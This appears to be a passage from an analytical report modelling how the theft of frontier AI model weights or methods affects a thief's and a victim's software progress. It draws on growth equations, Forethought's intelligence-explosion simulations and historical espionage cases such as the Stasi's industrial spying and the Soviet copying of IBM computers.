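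The reply was that stealing a model that can automate AI research gives the thief the model itself, which then speeds up the development of its successor. Neither is true of counting a rival's nuclear weapons, since the count gives you no weapons and having more weapons barely helps you build the next one. Both sides agreed that differences in compute would still matter. The participant who was relaxed about theft expected compute to matter more than weights, which would make the situation more like the nuclear one.

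In the example, Y's shortage of compute delays it by 32 months over the two steps, and the stolen weights save it 18 months. At λ = 0.7, the shortage delays Y by only about 17 months, so the weights matter about as much as the compute. The nuclear comparison is therefore weaker if parallel research involves a lot of duplication. It is also of little use for the period just after a theft, when the victim has to act before it can find out how fast the thief is moving.

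Both sides might get some of the same reassurance without a theft if each gave the other limited access to its models through an online service. But it would be hard for either side to prove that the model it offered was its most powerful.

### Leads under steady and accelerating growth

Davidson examines a similar race between whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes never changes, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would stay eight times as large.

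The ratio does change if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. A country that starts with eight times its rival's output has 15 times as much by the time its own output has doubled, and 71 times as much once it has grown tenfold. The smaller country follows the same curve a fixed time behind, so this is equivalent to a software lead when r is above 1.

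The leader in Davidson's analysis needs a head start in output, but an AI developer with more chips pulls ahead in software even if a theft has just made its rival's software equal to its own. If compute stays fixed, its lead also widens at r = 1.

Trade weakens the argument as applied to countries. If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows as a single larger economy, so a country can outgrow it only by starting with more than half of world output. Developers could challenge a leader in the same way by pooling their chips and results. OpenBrain's American rivals could do this, since together they have 50% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%.

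Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A leader has to make discoveries, while followers can adopt or steal them, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even a chart in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and says he is less certain of this point than of any other.

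RAND describes the same disagreement about early leads in advanced AI. Some expect rivals to imitate the leader and eventually catch up, while others expect the leader to use its advantage to make catching up permanently harder. The compute formulas are consistent with both views. Copying narrows the software gap, but the gap widens again unless the copying continues or the follower gets more chips.

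### What shared public research changes

The compute formulas leave out anything either side learns from the other after the theft, though many discoveries spread. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, argues that publications, freely available models and researchers who change jobs carry new AI methods across borders within months or even weeks. The advantage then goes to whoever has the resources to build on those methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that most advances by one country quickly reach the other, so the quality of models depends mainly on the compute behind them.

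The present gap between American and Chinese labs supports this. Wang estimates that American labs lead by six to nine months. If they have seven times as much compute, and compute on both sides grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, the formula predicts a long-run delay of almost four years. If compute on both sides tripled every year, the predicted delay would still be 1.8 years. The actual gap may be shorter partly because American compute is divided among competing labs and Chinese labs use chips abroad. But so short a gap would be hard to explain if Chinese developers had to rediscover everything themselves.

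Suppose that every method the victim discovers becomes public after half a year. The thief can then never be more than half a year behind in methods, no matter how few chips it has. The next table uses the same assumptions as the first (c = 0.07 and λ = 0.7) and shows the victim's advantage in software after three years:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 5.5 times | 13 times | 60 times |
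| Everything public after half a year | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |

With delayed publication, the gap between the thief and the victim shrinks toward nothing as progress slows if r is below 1, and stays constant if r = 1. Above r = 1, the gap still widens, because the victim improves by more in each successive half-year. After four years at r = 1.4, the victim's software is 7.6 times as good as the thief's.

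Sharing also reduces what the thief gains. If the thief would have had the same methods half a year later, the theft saves it at most half a year. With 7% of the victim's compute, the thief would be half a year behind again about seven months after the theft. Once AI models do all the research, a theft that closed the whole gap between China and the United States would lose its effect after 8 to 12 months, by Wang's figures.

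If the victim publishes only some of its discoveries, the gap keeps growing, but more slowly. Suppose r = 1 and 30% of the victim's percentage improvement each year reaches the thief immediately and does not overlap with the thief's own discoveries. After three years, the victim's software is about 5 times as good as the thief's, instead of 13 times. To keep up, the thief would need to receive about 84% of the victim's progress.

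Having more chips is still an advantage when methods are public. With the same software and 7% of the victim's compute, the thief can run only 7% as many copies of an equally good model. Parrack makes this point about the whole economy and the armed forces, arguing that even if American and Chinese AI stayed equally capable, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers.

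## One theft compared with repeated theft

A single theft gives the thief a one-time jump in software level, which at most brings its later progress forward by a fixed amount of time. If the thief then falls behind again, it can steal again, much as follower countries keep copying a leader. Repeated theft can raise the thief's growth rate for as long as its access lasts.

### The diffusion equation

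Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed a simple equation for how quickly people adopt techniques that others have already invented. If F is the victim's software level, which grows at the rate g, and A is the thief's, then

dA/dt = μ(F − A)

Here μ is the rate at which the thief acquires the progress it lacks. At μ = 2 a year, the thief acquires about 15% of the missing progress every month, so the gap would halve about every four months if the victim made no further progress. The value of μ depends on how much the thief can steal and how well it can use what it steals. Nelson and Phelps made it depend on education, because better-educated American farmers had adopted new methods sooner.

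Dividing by A gives the thief's growth rate, μ(F/A − 1). A thief that is far behind grows quickly, but its growth slows as the gap narrows, until it equals g. Setting the two rates equal gives

A/F = μ/(μ + g)

With g = 1 and μ = 2, the thief's software ends up two thirds as good as the victim's, or about five months behind. Doubling μ to 4 raises the fraction to 80% and shortens the delay to less than three months, but the thief's long-run growth rate is still 1. The thief can grow faster than the victim only while it is catching up, because once it has caught up there is nothing left to copy.

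The thefts need not be continuous. If the thief stole all the victim's methods every six months and did no research of its own, its software would fall to 61% of the victim's level before each theft and then jump back to 100%. With one theft a year, it would fall to 37%. The software's average growth rate would be 1 in both cases.

If the victim's progress speeds up, the thief's delay shrinks but the gap in software quality widens. With g = 2 and μ still 2, the delay falls from 4.9 months to 4.2, but the thief's software is only half as good as the victim's.

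### What happens when access ends

Suppose the thief starts with software 20% as good as the victim's and has only human researchers. Without any theft, its software would improve at 0.35 a year (λ = 0.7, β = 1 and research effort growing at 0.5), while the victim's improves at 1. Adding the thief's own research to the diffusion equation, with μ = 2, gives these results for its software as a share of the victim's:

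| Years | No theft | One theft of all the victim's methods | Continuing theft | Theft that ends after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 5% | 16% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 67% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 67% | 4% |

When access ends after two years, the thief's growth rate falls from 1 to about 0.03, compared with 0.35 if it had never stolen anything. The rate drops this low because the thief's researchers skipped the easier discoveries and now face much harder ones. The growth rate takes about seven years to recover to half of 0.35. But the thief keeps what it stole, and in the fifth year its software is five times as good as it would have been without any theft.

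Repeated theft raises the thief's long-run growth rate here because the thief's own research could not sustain the victim's growth rate. If the thief's research effort were growing fast enough to reach that rate without theft, repeated theft would raise only the thief's level.

### East Germany's industrial spying

The most detailed evidence on long-running theft comes from East Germany. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Eastern bloc, so the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, recruited informants in Western companies and universities. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much the East German economy gained from this spying.

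The Stasi's database of what its informants sent survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989, with their dates, sources and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match the information to 16 industrial sectors. About 152,000 pieces matched at least one sector, and about 100,000 of these concerned computers and electronics.

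For each sector, they estimated total factor productivity in both countries from output, employment and investment. They tested whether East Germany caught up more over three years in sectors that had received more information, relative to their output, in the previous three years. They controlled for lasting differences between sectors, changes common to all sectors, the initial productivity gap, and patent applications in both countries as a proxy for ordinary research.

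A one-standard-deviation increase in information from the Stasi reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7% over three years. Almost all of the reduction came from faster growth in the East, and West German growth was unaffected. As a check, Glitz and Meyersson compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, none of which received this information, and found no similar pattern.

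Glitz and Meyersson also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. The affected sectors received less information and caught up more slowly. This is the closest the study comes to testing what happens when access ends. The estimated effect of information is more than twice as large as in the main analysis, but it is imprecise and, by the study's strictest significance test, could be due to chance. The main estimate passes that test for three-year periods, but over five years the effect is smaller and not clearly different from zero.

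Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. By that estimate, spying made it about 15% higher. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports that this gain was worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The estimate is sensitive to method, since the 2017 version of the paper put the gain at about 6%.

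By that earlier version's estimates, West Germany was about 3.1 times as productive as East Germany in 1972 and about 2.9 times as productive in 1989. The diffusion equation predicts a roughly constant ratio, but this match is weak support for it, because by the same estimates the ratio would have been about 3.1 without any spying.

Spying mattered more in computers and electronics, the sector East Germany spied on most. West Germany's advantage there still grew from 4.8 times to 5.2 times, but without the stolen information it would have reached about 6.6 times.

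### Why more information did not always help

In East Germany, a given amount of stolen information had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases where the gap with West Germany was smallest as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. It had no clear effect in the quarter with the largest gaps. This doesn't fit the diffusion equation's prediction, with a constant μ, that a thief gains most when it is furthest behind. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers closer to the frontier were better able to use what the spies sent. An AI developer far behind the leaders might likewise have a low μ even if it could steal everything.

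The quality of the information also mattered more than the quantity. The Stasi judged only 2.8% of the pieces it assessed to be very valuable, but these seem to have produced most of the gains.

Stolen information also displaced East Germany's own research. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced patent applications over the next three years by about half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but such displacement would make losing access most damaging. In the earlier example, the thief's researchers kept working at full strength while it stole. If they had done less research, its growth would have fallen even further when access ended.

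In a *Science* article excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader." The historian Kristie Macrakis, who also studied the Stasi's databases, said that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research, and that East Germany's attempt to make an advanced memory chip in the 1980s ended in a fiasco. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the case of one of the Stasi's most capable spies to question whether the agency's work had much economic relevance.

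East Germany lost its informants when the country collapsed in 1990. Its companies then had to compete with Western ones that had decades more experience with productive research. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether dependence on espionage contributed to the East German companies' poor performance. Any such effect would be hard to separate from the other effects of reunification.

### The atomic bomb and the IBM System/360

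A few thefts can be enough if the thief has a fixed goal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb and key information about how to detonate it. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. The historian David Holloway believes the spies saved the Soviet Union months or even years, according to a summary by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

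The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951) knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States after mid-1946, although there were later breaches in Britain. The Soviet Union still tested its first bomb in 1949. It did not need to keep up with later American designs to have a working bomb, so it could not lose the time it had saved.

Computers kept improving while the Soviet bloc copied them. In the late 1960s, KGB agents evidently took an IBM System/360 from West Germany, and Time reports that this was the start of the Soviet bloc's Ryad series. Soviet planners hoped that copying IBM would save time and money, but the program was at least three years behind schedule, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the machines as effectively reverse-engineered from the System/360, and as important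 to the bloc but backward by Western standards.

According to the CIA, IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, helped the developers of the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers more than IBM's hardware did. The agency also noted that copying committed the bloc to staying compatible with IBM's architecture, so the bloc's later computers would have to follow IBM's after a delay.

The CIA estimated in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) that, by the mid-1980s, the United States was at least three years ahead of the Soviet Union in internal memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. It attributed the lag partly to managers who had little reason to risk new technology and to poor coordination between design institutes and factories. In the diffusion equation, such problems lower μ, no matter how good the spies are. These are U.S. intelligence estimates of an adversary,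 and they do not show how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without copying.

### Theft that slows the victim

The diffusion equation treats the victim's growth rate as fixed, but repeated theft might reduce it. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) studied 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage, mostly against US companies and for China's benefit. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by about 40% within five years. Companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which suggests that the theft caused it.

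If an AI developer cut its research effort by 40%, its progress would at first be about 30% slower at λ = 0.7. A thief that depended on its discoveries would slow down too. But leading AI developers may be less vulnerable than the average company. Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where stolen technology is less likely to become outdated quickly.

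American exports in the targeted industries also fell by about 40% over ten years, though this estimate is less certain. The paper found no evidence that China gained a larger share of international markets as a result. A thief can therefore weaken its victim without gaining as much as the victim loses.

### Stolen blueprints and stolen researchers

The historical comparison fails in one important way, because a stolen research model can do research, unlike the documents and machines that East Germany and the Soviet Union stole. A thief that loses access could keep making discoveries with the last model it stole.

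How much this helps depends on the thief's compute. Suppose that AI models do all the research for both sides, r is 1, λ is 0.7 and the thief can build better models from what it learns. If the thief has 7% of the victim's compute, its software improves at about 0.16 a year after access ends, compared with 0.03 for the thief with human researchers. If it has 29%, which is Parrack's estimate for a leading Chinese lab compared with an American one, the rate is 0.42. The victim's software improves at 1 a year, so three years after access ends, the thief's software is 6% as good as the victim's if it has 7% of the compute, and 14% as good if it has 29%. The software of the thief that stole only methods would be 4% as good.

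Stealing a research model might also crowd out less of the thief's own research than stealing blueprints did in East Germany. The blueprints substituted for East German research, whereas a stolen model makes the thief's research cheaper. The thief would have more reason to invest in research, although it might still wait and steal the victim's next discovery if that were cheaper.

The model could also make further thefts more useful. Soviet engineers needed years to turn IBM's designs into working computers, while a thief with suitable chips can run stolen weights almost immediately. If the model can also read stolen code and adapt it to the thief's hardware, μ rises and the thief follows the victim more closely.

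## Ceilings, training time and short horizons

The difference between a level effect and a growth-rate effect concerns the long run, but a race between AI developers could end within a few years. *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories* (Temple, 2003) argued that growth theory's traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided, partly because it draws too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. Romer's β of exactly zero is such an assumption. If β were 0.1 instead, the boosted growth rate in the earlier Romer example would take about nine years to halve, so a thief planning three years ahead could ignore the difference.

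Economic history partly supports this view. Most of the US growth that Jones analyzed came from changes with only level effects. Longer schooling added about 0.5 percentage points a year, and the rising share of people doing research added about 0.7. A forecaster in 1950 who counted only the 0.3 points from population growth would have expected income per person to rise by 16% in 50 years, but at the actual rate of about 2% a year, it grew to 2.7 times its 1950 level. Jones and John Fernald similarly estimated in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) that up to 75% of growth over the previous 50 years may have come from such changes.

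Those adjustments lasted for decades partly because the changes that caused them were gradual. Average schooling rose by a little under a year per decade during the twentieth century, then leveled off. A theft changes research effort almost immediately, so most of the extra growth comes early.

### A race that ends before progress fades

In Eth and Davidson's fading case, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. They very roughly estimate that frontier AI capacity has recently grown 64-fold a year, but that figure includes the effect of more hardware.

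Suppose a thief gains this fading loop, while a rival's software doubles every six months indefinitely. In the long run the rival has the higher growth rate, because the thief's falls toward zero. The table shows how many times better each one's software is than at the start:

| Years | Thief with the fading loop | Rival with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 4 |
| 2 | 180 | 16 |
| 3 | 430 | 64 |
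| 5 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 4,100 |

The rival overtakes the thief after a little over five years, when both have improved about 1,500-fold. If the race is to a lower level than that, the thief wins, and it needs to reach that level only once, as the Soviet Union did with its first atomic bomb.

Progress could be much faster and still slow down. Eth and Davidson also consider a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The developer then makes about five years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first year, one and a half years' worth in the second, and about one year's worth in the third.

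### What a ceiling does to the thief's lead

Software cannot improve forever. As Forethought points out, no algorithm will ever let a basic calculator match a top human expert. Growth stops when software reaches its ceiling, with or without a theft, so a theft could never have a growth-rate effect in the strict sense. It could still have an enormous level effect if the thief would otherwise have stopped far below the ceiling. If the thief would have reached the ceiling anyway, the theft only gets it there sooner.

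Forethought's simulations of a software intelligence explosion, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, include a ceiling by making r fall by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero. This rule can be applied to the earlier example in which stolen software was four times as good as the thief's own. Let r start at 1.4, with λ = 0.7, and put the ceiling a million times above the thief's original software. The table compares the thief's software with what it would have had without the theft:

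| Years after the theft | No ceiling | With the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times as good | 4 times as good |
| 1 | 6.1 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 13 times | 6.4 times |
| 3 | 104 times | 6.2 times |
| 5 | beyond the model's range | 3.1 times |
| 10 | beyond the model's range | 1.3 times |

With the ceiling, r drops below 1 once software is about 50 times as good as the thief's was before the theft, long before it approaches a millionfold improvement. Growth peaks at about 1.6 a year instead of rising without limit. The theft still saves the thief 1.2 years, but software improves very little in that time near the ceiling.

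A ceiling also helps a thief with fewer chips than the victim. The victim's progress slows first as it nears the ceiling, and the thief catches up in software quality. But Eth and Davidson describe the ultimate limit as a limit on what a fixed amount of hardware can do, so the victim's larger stock of chips would probably still support more capable AI.

### Forethought's estimate of the ceiling

Forethought's simulations begin with the same 900-fold increase in research labor that its interviewers asked researchers to imagine. Three parameters largely determine what happens next:

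- The initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024, is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to software research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6.
- The ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. The simulations hold compute fixed, and Forethought attributes half of recent progress to compute, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

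These chances apply to a leading developer. At the λ of 0.6 that Forethought uses, a thief with 7% of the leader's compute takes about five times as long to follow the same path. If the leader made three years of progress in one year, the thief would need about five years to make the same progress, which is slower than the frontier's recent pace. A thief with 29% of the compute would need about two years.

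Forethought estimates the distance to the ceiling in two steps. It first assumes that training the initial AI takes 10^28 computing operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a gain of four orders of magnitude, or between two and six given the uncertainty. It then guesses how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People live too short a time to train their brains fully, much of what they learn is irrelevant to AI research, and brain cells communicate slowly. Multiplying such factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because it may have counted some gains twice.

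Forethought acknowledges that this involves a lot of guesswork. The total would far exceed any measured gain. The largest gain Forethought reports is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about three and a half orders of magnitude, most of which depended on larger training runs.

Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites, expect much less progress and doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If the ceiling were that close, only about a year's worth of AI progress would remain, so no speed-up could produce three years' worth. Even in four out of ten of Forethought's own simulations, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, which makes ten years of progress in one year impossible in those cases.

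The rule that r declines steadily could be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen far below the ceiling if later gains required enormous experiments, or they might stay high until AI is within a factor of ten of it. Ord adds that progress could stall at a limit below that of intelligence, such as the limit of what neural networks can do or of what the available training data contain. A new approach to AI might raise that limit.

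### The time around the loop

Even without a ceiling, accelerating progress might never approach infinity. The equations used so far assume that every improvement immediately adds to the research workforce, but a developer first has to find the improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Under the rule dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year if improvements feed back continuously. If they feed back only once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

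Reaching infinity in a finite time takes infinitely many trips around the loop, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the first loop takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into two years. If the loops instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so only finitely many fit into any finite period. Larger gains per loop cannot make up for this, but if the loops shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

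Some faster-than-exponential paths never reach infinity, even when feedback is continuous. Ord gives the example of dA/dt = A log A, which might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. If the software level, A, started at 2.7, it would reach 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that software will reach infinity. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30%, and keep rising in that pattern indefinitely, without software reaching infinity.

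Ord thinks the generation time will probably hit a minimum. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but those gains would soon run out unless the model also improved, and better pretraining takes months. Once generations stopped getting shorter, growth would settle at a high but constant exponential rate until it neared a ceiling, provided each generation still improved software by the same percentage. For a thief that joined this process, the theft would look like a growth-rate effect during the exponential phase and a level effect afterward.

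### Training runs on fewer chips

Having fewer chips slows a thief more than the formula for research speed suggests, because the time a training run takes is inversely proportional to the number of chips. With 7% of the victim's chips, research takes 6.4 times as long at λ = 0.7, but a training run takes 14 times as long. A run that takes the victim two months would take the thief 29 months.

Stealing the model saves the thief one such run, so thieves with the fewest chips save the most training time. The thief must still train the successor unless it steals again.

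Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion without necessarily preventing it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could make its runs three times as short and still have a tenfold gain left for better models. If every run takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, even an endless series of runs fits into a finite period. The table applies their calculation to thieves with different shares of the victim's chips, assuming that everyone starts with a run of the same size:

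| Share of the victim's compute | First run | All later runs too, if each takes 90% as long as the last | If each takes 75% as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the victim) | 2 months | 1.7 years | 8 months |
| 29% | 7 months | 5.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 7% | 29 months | 24 years | 9.5 years |

A thief would probably train smaller models or keep improving the stolen one, despite the limits of both approaches, rather than accept a 29-month training run.

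Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the delay if a developer trains every generation from scratch. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Forethought's later simulations include training time in the initial speed-up. In those simulations, shortening training runs as progress accelerates barely changes the results, partly because a developer can also allow longer runs when progress slows.

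### Telling a long adjustment from a lasting change

The most useful data on whether a thief's extra growth will last would be how long each doubling of its software takes while its staff and compute stay fixed. At λ = 0.7, the sixth doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the first if r is 0.7, but half as long if r is 1.4.

How soon the difference between the two values of r becomes visible depends on the pace of progress. If software initially improves at a rate of 1 a year, it is 2.4 times as good after a year with the lower r and 3.1 times as good with the higher one. Current measurements of algorithmic progress are too rough to separate the two reliably. The difference is much clearer if the first doubling takes only a month, because five doublings then take about eight months at the lower r and four at the higher one.

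Analysts would also need figures for staff, chips and how the chips are divided between research and other uses, because a surge in hiring or hardware can look like a stronger feedback loop. Eth and Davidson propose that companies continuously measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Shrinking generation times would suggest that acceleration could continue, while constant ones would rule out growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

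A thief probably wouldn't provide such reports. Outsiders could estimate its chips from satellite images, as Cottier and Bye did for Horinger, and use the time between its model releases as a rough guide to its generation time. Neither method would show how much of its progress came from its own research and how much from further theft.

Even complete data would cover only the past, and according to Ord, measurements over a limited range cannot prove or rule out an explosion, because returns can improve or worsen later. Both the current value of r and its trend are therefore worth tracking, since a steady decline in r might be an early sign of a ceiling.

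The choice of measure can also make steady progress look as if it is accelerating. Progress in computer chess is roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity because a model had become perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test, even though other systems could still be far more capable.
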